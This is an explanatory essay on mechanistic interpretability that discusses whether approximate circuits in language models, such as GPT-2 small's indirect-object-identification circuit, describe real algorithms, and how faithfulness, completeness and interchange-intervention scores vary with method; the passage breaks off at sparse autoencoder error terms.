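# Approximate interpretability circuits: idealizations, real patterns or convenient summaries

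## Circuits, algorithms and the unexplained remainder

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Training gradually adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network to fit data, so no programmer writes the procedure the network ends up following, and researchers try to work it out afterwards. They usually explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that they say produces that behaviour. Examples of such behaviours are continuing a repeated sequence and indirect object identification (finishing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something). Researchers often also claim that the circuit carries out a simple algorithm.

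A circuit running on its own usually gives somewhat different outputs from the whole network, and the algorithm attributed to the circuit fails to predict some of what the network does. This mismatch is the residual error. It raises the question of whether the description states the algorithm the network really runs or only approximates something else. Philosophers have debated related questions for decades, such as what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation and how a false model can explain anything.

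### How a transformer works

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes them for non-specialists. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and learns by predicting the next token. Given "To be or not to", a good model assigns most of the probability to "be". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

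Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between tokens by computing, for each token, a weighted mix of information from other tokens. For example, the vector for "it" can come to carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP block then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one.

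*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each head and MLP block takes its input from a shared running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. (The residual stream is unrelated to residual error.) Any later component can therefore use what any earlier one added. This makes it natural to draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and an edge wherever one component takes in what another has added.

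Makou and colleagues use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that "recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance" on a task, so the definition itself allows a circuit to be inexact. They also point out that what counts as the circuit depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the match. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, looks for circuits whose nodes are single neurons, which are much smaller than heads.

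### Removing parts and swapping values

To find out which parts of a network matter, researchers remove some and observe the effect, a method called ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares it to lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a brain region gives evidence of its function. Because later components use the removed component's output, the researcher has to replace that output with another value: zero, its average over a set of inputs, its usual value with random noise added, or its value on a different input.

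The same operation tests a whole circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* sets every node outside the circuit to its average and lets the nodes inside compute as usual. Faithfulness measures how close the result comes to the intact network, on a scale where 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the full network's score. A companion measure, completeness, comes from ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the remaining network should do no better than one with every part ablated. Any of these replacement values can distort the result. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports the criticism that averages can push a network into states that never occur in ordinary use, and can remove variation that the network depends on.

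Geiger and colleagues observe a more basic limit of ablation, which can show whether a network uses a concept but not how. To study how, researchers replace a value with one from another run instead of deleting it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers run the model on "the capital of France is" and again on "the capital of Italy is", storing the internal activity each time. They then rerun the France prompt with one component's activity replaced by its activity on the Italy prompt. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about which country is in question. The swap reveals nothing about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

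This operation goes by the name of activation patching or interchange intervention. It becomes a test of an algorithm once there is an algorithm to make predictions, and Geiger and colleagues work through an example small enough to follow by hand. The input is four shapes, in two pairs. The output is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

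- Y1 is True if the first two shapes are the same.
- Y2 is True if the last two shapes are the same.
- The output is True if Y1 equals Y2.

If the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, then Y1 is True and Y2 is False, so the algorithm outputs False. If the source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, then its Y1 is False. Copying that value into the base run while leaving Y2 unchanged makes both variables False, so they agree and the output changes to True.

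The researcher then performs the same operation on a neural network that solves the task. Suppose the hypothesis is that four particular neurons represent Y1. The researcher records their activity on the source input, inserts it into the run on the base input and reads off the answer. If the network also switches to True, the hypothesis has passed one test. The test is demanding because the correct answer for the base input is still False, so the algorithm has to predict a specific wrong answer.

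With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, hence 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source for each intermediate variable. Interchange intervention accuracy, a score that goes back to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), summarises the outcome of such tests:

accuracy = swaps where network and algorithm give the same output ÷ all swaps tried

If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score measures only how often the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of their example network by hand so that the algorithm would pass every test. An algorithm that passes every test is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model that predicts the same effects for corresponding interventions.

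### Algorithms and lists of parts

The neuroscientist David Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, argued that the nervous system needs to be described at several nearly independent levels. He listed four, but the standard version, from his 1982 book *Vision*, has three. The computational level describes the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to get from input to output. The implementation level describes how physical parts carry out those steps. A cash register, one of Marr's examples, solves the problem of addition. It might add digits column by column and carry, using either cogs or transistors.

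*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models and puts circuits at the implementation level, alongside artificial neurons. That seems right for a bare circuit. A list of heads and edges identifies where something happens, but a person could know the whole list without knowing what the parts do. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) accordingly separates finding the subgraph from interpreting each of its components.

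In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) likewise divide an explanation into a "what" (the algorithm) and a "where" (its location in the network). A mapping joins the two by translating the activity of particular neurons into values of the algorithm's variables. Someone who calls a circuit an algorithm is claiming all three. In the shapes example, saying that eight neurons matter only lists the parts. To give an algorithm and its location, one would have to say that four of the neurons hold the result of comparing the first pair, the other four hold the result for the second pair, and the next step compares the two results. Anyone who claims this is committed to a prediction for every swap.

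Writing out every arithmetical operation a network performs on an input gives a formal proof that the network produces its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the straightforward explanation. Such an explanation is always available and exact, but it is close to useless because it is neither short nor illuminating. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) considers the related question of whether a network's sequence of matrices is already an algorithm. It proposes keeping the definition of an algorithm and singling out the programs that have a description much more compact than the program itself. Interpretability researchers want compact descriptions, but for most trained networks, those found so far contain some error.

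### Three things that can be inexact

People say loosely that a circuit is "approximate", and the word can refer to any of three mismatches.

A circuit may leave out components that contribute to the behaviour or include some that do not. Faithfulness and completeness scores provide evidence about these errors, and researchers can calculate both without proposing an algorithm.

Someone could pick out exactly the neurons that solve the shapes task and still misdescribe the algorithm they carry out. Interchange intervention accuracy is the relevant score for this kind of error. An algorithm might also be correct while the list of parts is too short, because other components carry out the same steps in parallel.

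The network may also make mistakes on the task. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers and gets 3% of the sums wrong. A faithful circuit should get the same sums wrong, because faithfulness is a match with the network, not with arithmetic. An algorithm for perfect addition will mispredict the network on all of those sums. We can't tell from the error rate whether this counts against the algorithm as a description of the network or only shows that the network sometimes makes mistakes in running it.

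Success at the task does not guarantee a match with the algorithm either. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the correct output on all four combinations. The algorithm under test has two intermediate variables. Each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs, which makes 32 swaps in total. The network and the algorithm disagree on six swaps and agree on the other 26, an accuracy of 81.25 percent.

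### The argument from inexactness

The problem can now take the form of a short argument, where A is whatever algorithm researchers have attributed to a circuit.

1. If a network runs algorithm A, then A predicts the network's behaviour, both on ordinary inputs and under interventions on the parts that carry A's variables.
2. A predicts that behaviour only partly.
3. So the network does not run A.

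The first premise is close to the field's own standard. For Sharkey and colleagues, validating an interpretation means asking whether it makes good predictions about the network, including what happens when a component is ablated or activated. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) counts an algorithm as a faithful interpretation only if its causal mechanisms are an abstraction of the network's. Interventions belong in the test because many algorithms compute the same function (there are dozens of ways to sort a list), so matching outputs alone cannot show which one the network uses.

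Researchers concede the second premise fairly readily. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a graded score because perfect abstraction is unlikely for networks trained on complex empirical tasks. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise treats exact abstraction as the strict criterion but measures a degree of match in practice. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports a substantial improvement in faithfulness for circuits built from very small parts, but still describes the result as "by no means maximally faithful".

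That last admission concerns the circuit's components, so it does not by itself show that the algorithm is mistaken. A circuit may have low faithfulness only because it is missing some components. Failures support the second premise only if they are failures of the algorithm's own predictions.

The argument also depends on what "predicts" means. If it means "predicts without exception", the argument is valid and leads to the drastic conclusion that, for any network with even a small residual error, the full trace of its arithmetic may be the only true account of how it computes. If it means "predicts for the most part", the premises no longer contradict each other and nothing follows. Geiger and colleagues allow for the looser reading by letting the user choose a cutoff above which an algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction. They add that the right measure depends on the situation,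 and that safety might demand a perfect match on some kinds of input. This is sensible as engineering, but it doesn't explain what makes it true, at 90 percent or at 99, that the network is running this algorithm and not a similar one.

There are four possible replies. The near-implementation reply is that a network can run an algorithm in some respects or to some degree, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a way to specify those respects by tying implementation to a chosen class of interventions. The idealization reply is that the algorithm is a deliberate falsehood of a kind common in science, and its errors do not count against it in the ordinary way. The real-pattern reply is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a regularity can be real despite its exceptions. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*,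 already describe the search for a network's functional components as a search for patterns in his sense. The convenient-summary reply is to accept the conclusion but keep the circuit anyway. Similarly, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, would judge a way of dividing up a network by its usefulness for understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

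## Faithfulness: what it means to recover 87 percent

When researchers say a circuit accounts for most of a behaviour, they are usually referring to a faithfulness score. The best-known score, 87 percent, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. GPT-2 small is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, released by OpenAI in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but researchers still test new methods on its circuit for this task.

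### The circuit on one prompt

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

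A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

To find heads that carry out these steps, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced what one head sends along one route with what it sends on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. Once they had the heads that act directly on the output, they looked for the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. They ended up with 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes. On the example prompt, these do the following:

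- At "went", the word after the first "John", two previous token heads store the information that the preceding word was "John".
- At the second "John", three duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Four induction heads arrive at the same information by another route. They attend to the word that followed "John" last time, which they can find because of what the previous token heads stored there.
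- At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up this record from the second "John" and pass it on to the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
- Also at "to", three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads do the reverse and lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes.
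- Eight backup name mover heads matter little until something disables the regular name movers.

The evidence for these roles is uneven. It is good for the name movers. When one of them attends fully to a name, its output puts that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The evidence is weaker for the duplicate token and induction heads, where Wang and colleagues list several checks they skipped for lack of time.

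One of their experiments closely resembles an interchange intervention. They took the output of the S-inhibition heads from a version of the sentence in which Mary and John exchange roles, and copied it into the original run. If these heads carry the information about which name to avoid, the model should now answer "John". It did, and the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. Reversing only the position information brought the difference to −0.99, while reversing only the name information brought it to 1.77. So the network relies mostly on where the repeated name first occurred, and less on what the name is. The three steps above describe the effect correctly but don't mention this reliance on position.

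### The missing 13 percent

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small with every head outside it ablated. Each ablated head produced its average output over prompts from the same template with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These averages keep the grammatical information and remove the information about which name occurs twice. The logit difference fell by 0.46:

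3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10

0.46 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 13 percent missing

3.10 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 87 percent recovered

The 87 percent is therefore a share of an average logit difference, not the share of prompts on which the circuit gets the right name. The three-step algorithm outputs a name, so it does not predict the size of the logit difference. A network with a logit difference of 3.10 in favor of "Mary" follows the three steps as well as one with a difference of 3.56.

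The score measures the 26 heads together with a dozen MLP blocks, all of which Wang and colleagues left running. Nobody had explained what those blocks contributed, but Wang and colleagues found that the model can no longer do the task if they ablate all the blocks after the first at once.

### Backup heads, completeness and minimality

To check whether they had missed anything, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by just 5 percent instead of collapsing, because other heads took over copying the name. This is how they found the eight backup heads. Four behave much like name movers, and two copy both names equally. The negative heads changed as well, and one of them began to favour the right answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup behaviour comes from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so makes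 networks better at working without them.

Backup heads are consistent with the algorithm, since something still outputs the remaining name, but they show that a faithful circuit can omit much of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a network with two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the whole task. One sub-circuit would be perfectly faithful but only half of the explanation, so they added two more criteria.

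Completeness requires the circuit and the whole network to stay alike when both lose the same parts. Let F be the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the whole model and K any set of heads from the circuit. The following quantity should be small for every K:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the imaginary network, let C be the first sub-circuit and let K be all of C. Removing K leaves nothing of C, but M still does the task with the second sub-circuit, so the difference is large. The simpler completeness check, which ablates the whole circuit and keeps the rest, is the case where K equals C.

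Minimality rules out unnecessary heads. For each head in the circuit, there must be some set K of other heads such that, once K is removed, also removing the head noticeably changes the score. The definition needs K because removing a backup head has little effect while the name movers are working.

Every head passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference, though some effects were small. Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave low incompleteness. Wang and colleagues then used a greedy search, which adds one head at a time to K to maximize incompleteness. It reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. So although the circuit and the network agree fairly well when intact, they can disagree almost completely when the same few heads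 are removed from both. One of the sets the search found consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and Wang and colleagues could not explain why such mixtures have so large an effect.

A naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, a better faithfulness score than the 26-head circuit's. But ablating a whole class of heads showed that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the full network's performance held up much better than the circuit's. Choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore favor the less complete one. The naive circuit probably scored well because it omits two heads that lower the logit difference, which offsets its other omissions.

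### How the score moves with the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with variations that a careful researcher might equally well have chosen. They list six choices that go into an ablation experiment, and no two of the seven well-known studies they compared made all six the same way.

Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one of them. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, the scores were substantially higher. Replacing the averages with activity from a single three-name prompt lowered the scores, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies. Some combinations of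 these choices gave scores above 100 percent, meaning the ablated network preferred the right name more strongly than the intact one did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning it preferred the wrong name. Ablating edges at specific positions, the combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, gave a median score well over 100 percent.

Seemingly trivial details mattered too. Scores rose with the number of prompts behind the averages, and they depended on which of the two names came first. (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports much worse results for automatically discovered circuits, with many scores near or below zero on variants of the prompts.)

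The effect of the replacement value is easier to see in a different circuit, which helps a model recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When average activity is used throughout the model, it guesses and is right about a third of the time. When the activity comes from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy drops to zero because that activity carries a specific wrong answer. In the second test, the circuit therefore has to overcome false information rather than make up for missing information.

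The order of averaging and dividing can also change the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100 percent, even though the circuit differs from the model on both prompts. Dividing first gives 75 percent and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores on the real data by dividing first.

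They found that scores varied widely between single prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute such extremes to the way the score is calculated. It divides by the size of the effect in the full model, which is close to zero on some prompts, so a small mismatch becomes an enormous percentage. When they measured the mismatch without dividing, it tended to be smaller on those prompts. The outliers are therefore little evidence against the circuit, but they make the average of these percentages a poor summary.

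### A network with a known program

Miller and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithms are already known. A tool called Tracr compiles a written program directly into the weights of a small transformer, without any training. One of these networks computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

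In this network, one edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the program uses only the information it carries about each character's position. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation method. Setting it to zero destroys the position information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Replacing it with activity from another input preserves that information, because the third character is in third place in both inputs, so by that test the edge does not belong to the circuit.

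Earlier researchers had included the edge in the "true" circuit and concluded that three automatic discovery methods failed to recover that circuit fully. But all three methods used or approximated replacement with borrowed activity, which requires a different circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and used this different circuit as the correct answer, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

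The algorithm here is known because somebody wrote it down in advance, but the circuit still changes with the method of ablation. Zero ablation identifies everything the network needs for the task, while substituting activity from another input identifies what it needs once everything the two inputs have in common is in place. The circuit in GPT-2 small also depends on the method. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if that can be taken for granted.

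### What the percentage compares

A recovery percentage compares a network's normal output with its output when the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. Different ways of making the replacement give different comparisons, and there is no single correct value.

This calculation does not use the three-step algorithm, so the 87 percent figure does not measure how accurate the algorithm is. Swapping the S-inhibition heads' output gives better evidence about the algorithm, because the algorithm predicts how the swap will change the model's answer.

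The missing 13 percent therefore doesn't support the second premise of the argument from inexactness, but a defender of the circuit can't cite the 87 percent as a measure of partial truth either.

### Newer tests and benchmarks

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) later made these comparisons stricter and more explicit in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which turned the ideal of a circuit into three statistical tests. The circuit and the full network should be equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. Once the circuit is removed, the rest of the network's performance should be unrelated to that of the full network. The circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. Two compiled circuits passed all three tests. The indirect object identification circuit failed all three, and about 20 percent of its edges could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.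 Yet it was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 percent the size of the full model, which would be hard to explain if it were an arbitrary selection of parts.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They point out that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two aims: finding the parts that help a network do a task, and finding all the parts that affect its behaviour, including ones that hurt performance. The negative name movers belong in a circuit only under the second aim. *MIB* scores each aim separately, over circuits that range from 0.1 percent of the network's edges to all of them. The first score rewards high faithfulness, while the second measures the distance from a perfect match, so overshooting counts as an error. The benchmark also fixes which replacement input goes with each prompt, so everyone runs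 the same test.

A community competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), adopted both scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the second score penalises methods for correctly finding components with a negative effect, since including those components lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification, so they could check directly whether a method finds the right edges. The method with the closest match on GPT-2 small scored 0.28 on this test, where 1 is perfect and random selection scored 0.44. The close match and the low score come from different models, and they ran this slow method on fewer examples, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to treat a close match as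 proof that a method has found the right parts.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tests whether faithfulness at least picks the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size and counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the intact network's answer on new prompts. Among circuits from four automatic methods, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method. Choosing by faithfulness reduced agreement with the intact network by only one or two percentage points on average. Agreement was also measured in ablated runs, so this is partly a disagreement between two scores. In a more informative follow-up, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the intact network's activity outside the circuits, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. They made up to 50 attempts per pair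 and counted one reversal as a success, so the result shows that the replacement activity can determine which circuit looks better, but not how often such a change matters.

Sampling error is a separate problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that circuit studies seldom report uncertainty. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals that stay valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when the results look favorable. In Asiaee's test, the three name movers alone recover about 96 percent of the logit difference in GPT-2 small, more than Wang and colleagues' 26 heads.

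The two figures come from opposite procedures. Asiaee starts from an altered prompt and copies in the heads' activity from the original one. The name movers' activity already contains the choice of "Mary", which other heads helped make in the original run. The interval around the 96 percent is narrow, but it would be just as narrow if the three heads explained very little. Asiaee accepts that the method certifies only the estimate and doesn't show that the score captures the mechanism.

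Some recent circuit studies make their claims relative to the method used. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports effects under several kinds of replacement instead of assuming that the circuit is the same under all of them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses the three criteria of Wang and colleagues, but to support a narrower conclusion. Its main test keeps 67 heads working at the position where the model answers and leaves all earlier positions intact. The paper therefore takes the result as evidence about how the model reads out information it has already stored, and relies on other experiments to show how the information got there.

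## Residual error: noise, missing parts or a different mechanism

Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts 80 percent of the swaps that researchers try on a network. Whether the network really runs that algorithm depends on what is going on in the other 20 percent. There are four main possibilities:

- The failures may be noise, falling on inputs that have nothing in common, so that no short addition to the algorithm would predict them. This does the least damage to the claim that the network runs the algorithm. On the real-pattern view, it only adds to the length of the description.
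- A further mechanism may run alongside the algorithm and sometimes change the result. The network then does run the algorithm, but the algorithm is only part of the explanation.
- The network may use a different mechanism on some inputs. The claim is then true of the remaining inputs and false in general. In the extreme case the network never uses the algorithm, and the two merely agree most of the time.
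- The test may have caused the failures, for instance by putting the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Failures of this kind are no evidence against the algorithm.

Here, "noise" means that nobody has found a pattern in the failures, though someone still may. It doesn't mean chance, because a trained network normally computes the same output every time it gets the same input. Researchers can't tell from the size of the error which explanation is right. They have to check which inputs the circuit fails on and whether the failures persist under a different test.

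### Sorting inputs by where the algorithm holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a procedure for finding out where an algorithm fails. They first tried it on a copy of GPT-2 small that they had trained on a logic task. The input is six symbols, t0 to t5, and the output is True or False:

- o1 is true if t2 and t4 differ.
- o2 is true if t0 and t5 differ.
- o3 is true if t1 and t3 are the same.
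- The answer is (o1 and o2) or o3.

During training the network received only inputs and correct answers, so it could have learned another formula that always gives the same answers, such as (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3). It got 99.7 percent of test cases right. Li and colleagues discarded the inputs it got wrong so that the network's mistakes would not count against the algorithm.

They deliberately started with a hypothesis that was too crude. It placed a single variable, the answer itself, at one location in the network. To find that location, they used distributed alignment search, which leaves the network unchanged and looks for a direction in its activity that behaves as much like the variable as possible when its value is swapped between inputs. The search unsurprisingly found a near-perfect match at the end of the input. It also found a weaker match slightly earlier, with an interchange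 intervention accuracy of about 0.78.

To find out what was wrong with the weaker match, Li and colleagues sampled inputs and tried swaps in both directions between every pair. They linked two inputs if both swaps came out as the hypothesis predicted. They then searched for large groups in which at least 98 percent of the pairs were linked. The inputs separated into two groups, one in which "o1 and o2" was always false and one in which it was always true.

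This happens because the direction carries o3 and not the answer. When "o1 and o2" is false in both inputs, the answer is the same as o3, so copying o3 has the same effect as copying the answer. When "o1 and o2" is true in both, the answer is True whatever o3 is, so the swap again gives the predicted result. The hypothesis fails only on swaps between the groups. Suppose all three conditions are false in the base input, so its answer is False, and only o1 and o2 are true in the source input, so its answer is True. The hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the base's answer to True, but the swap only replaces one false o3 with another, so the answer stays False.

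This one hidden variable explains nearly all of the error. If o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time, independently of each other, then "o1 and o2" is true for a quarter of the inputs. The base and the source then belong to different groups in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of swaps. The prediction fails in the half of these where the source's o3 is false, which is 3/16 of all swaps. A direction that carried only o3 would therefore score about 81 percent, close to the 78 percent that Li and colleagues measured.

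They next trained two classifiers to predict which group a new input belongs to. One used the truth values of o1, o2 and o3, and the other used features of the network's activity. Both worked and mostly agreed with each other, which is evidence that the grouping was not an accident of the sample.

Li and colleagues then repaired the hypothesis by adding "o1 and o2" as a variable, and repeated the procedure. Again they found a near-perfect match late in the input and a weaker one earlier. Whether the weaker match failed depended on o1, so they split the new variable into o1 and o2, which gave the whole formula. The near-perfect match for "o1 and o2" is also evidence against the alternative formula, which never combines those two conditions on their own.

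The original claim, that this direction carries the answer, was false, even though its predictions were right 78 percent of the time. A better hypothesis removed the error without loosening the standard. The repair was easier than usual because Li and colleagues had written the formula themselves and already had names for the hidden variables. On an ordinary task, someone has to guess what the inputs in a group have in common. Li and colleagues also note that the procedure works only within a task and a hypothesis chosen beforehand, and that they tried it mainly on hypotheses with a single variable.

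### Entity binding and factual recall

The next test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google. Each prompt contains ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled one of the containers. Matching names to things is called entity binding. According to the hypothesis, the model finds the relevant statement's position in the list and then retrieves the name from that position. The model answered over 98 percent of the questions correctly, but only 24 percent of prompt pairs passed the swaps in both directions.

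The hypothesis mostly held when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last in the list, and mostly failed when it was the fourth to the ninth. Selecting prompts by this rule raised the accuracy to 90 percent, and a classifier based on features of the model's activity raised it to 98 percent. The model also answers questions about the middle of the list correctly, so it must be using something other than position there, or something in addition to it. "The model finds names by their position" is therefore a good description only near the ends of the list.

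The third test, on factual recall, used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, which can name the language people speak in a given city. Li and colleagues searched the model's activity for a part that carries a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. The best candidate was only 14.3 percent accurate on new pairs. When they sorted the inputs, they found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98 percent accuracy, and a large remainder where the swaps nearly always failed. They conclude that the candidate distinguishes a few large groups of cities but does not represent language in general.

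Success within a group is strong evidence only when the swaps should change the answer, as they should for list positions in Gemma. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that did nothing would also pass. The same is true in the logic task when "o1 and o2" holds in both inputs. When the answer should stay the same, the sorting may pick out inputs on which the hypothesis can hardly fail.

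A pattern in the failures may also not reveal their cause. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 indirect object identification prompts. They counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model produced was the right name, which is stricter than comparing the logits of the two names. The model failed on 93.3 percent of the prompts in which the object being given was "the keys", and on 7.5 percent of the others. A feature associated with cryptographic keys was active almost exclusively on the "keys" prompts, so it seemed a likely cause. But removing it slightly lowered accuracy on those prompts, from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. The high failure rate persisted in five random samples of prompts, but this feature was the strongest correlate of failure in only one of them. These errors are clearly not noise, but nobody has identified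 the mechanism behind them.

### Mechanisms left out

A mechanism that runs in parallel with others is easy to miss, because removing it may change nothing. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) addresses this by dividing the connections in a circuit into OR, AND and ADDER gates. In an OR gate, either of two parts, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting A alone has no effect because B still produces the answer, and vice versa, so a researcher who tests one part at a time would discard both. If the researcher instead starts with both corrupted and restores only A, the model produces the right answer again.

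An AND gate gives the opposite results, since corrupting either part destroys the answer and restoring only one is not enough to recover it. In an ADDER gate, each part contributes its own share, so both tests detect both parts. The paper combines the two kinds of intervention to find circuits that are complete as well as faithful.

The name mover heads in GPT-2 small and their backups behave much like an OR gate, but both carry out the same step of the algorithm. A parallel mechanism that does something different is more of a problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California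 ones changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model reasons in two steps. But shortcut reasoning also contributed to the original answer, so the two steps describe only part of how the model reaches "Austin".

Leaving components out of an explanation implies that they don't matter. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that this is a strong empirical claim and needs its own test. They built ten simulated systems with uncontroversial explanations, made broken versions for comparison, and tested more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Only scores based on interventions reliably distinguished the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only when the interventions also covered the variables that the explanation left out. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't meet this standard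 because it checks only the final output, so an explanation could score 100 percent and still be wrong about an intermediate step. A description with no residual error on one test may therefore still be incomplete.

Some of what a circuit leaves out may also be irrelevant to the algorithm. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) show that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reproduce the part of a model's output distribution that covers the most likely tokens. The remaining mismatch must then lie mainly among the less likely tokens. An algorithm that outputs a single name doesn't specify the probabilities of those tokens.

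### Error terms in autoencoders

Some methods keep the unexplained part in the explanation instead of dropping it. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that approximates a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are called features, and many of them correspond to recognisable concepts. The approximation is never exact, so an error term has to make up the difference:

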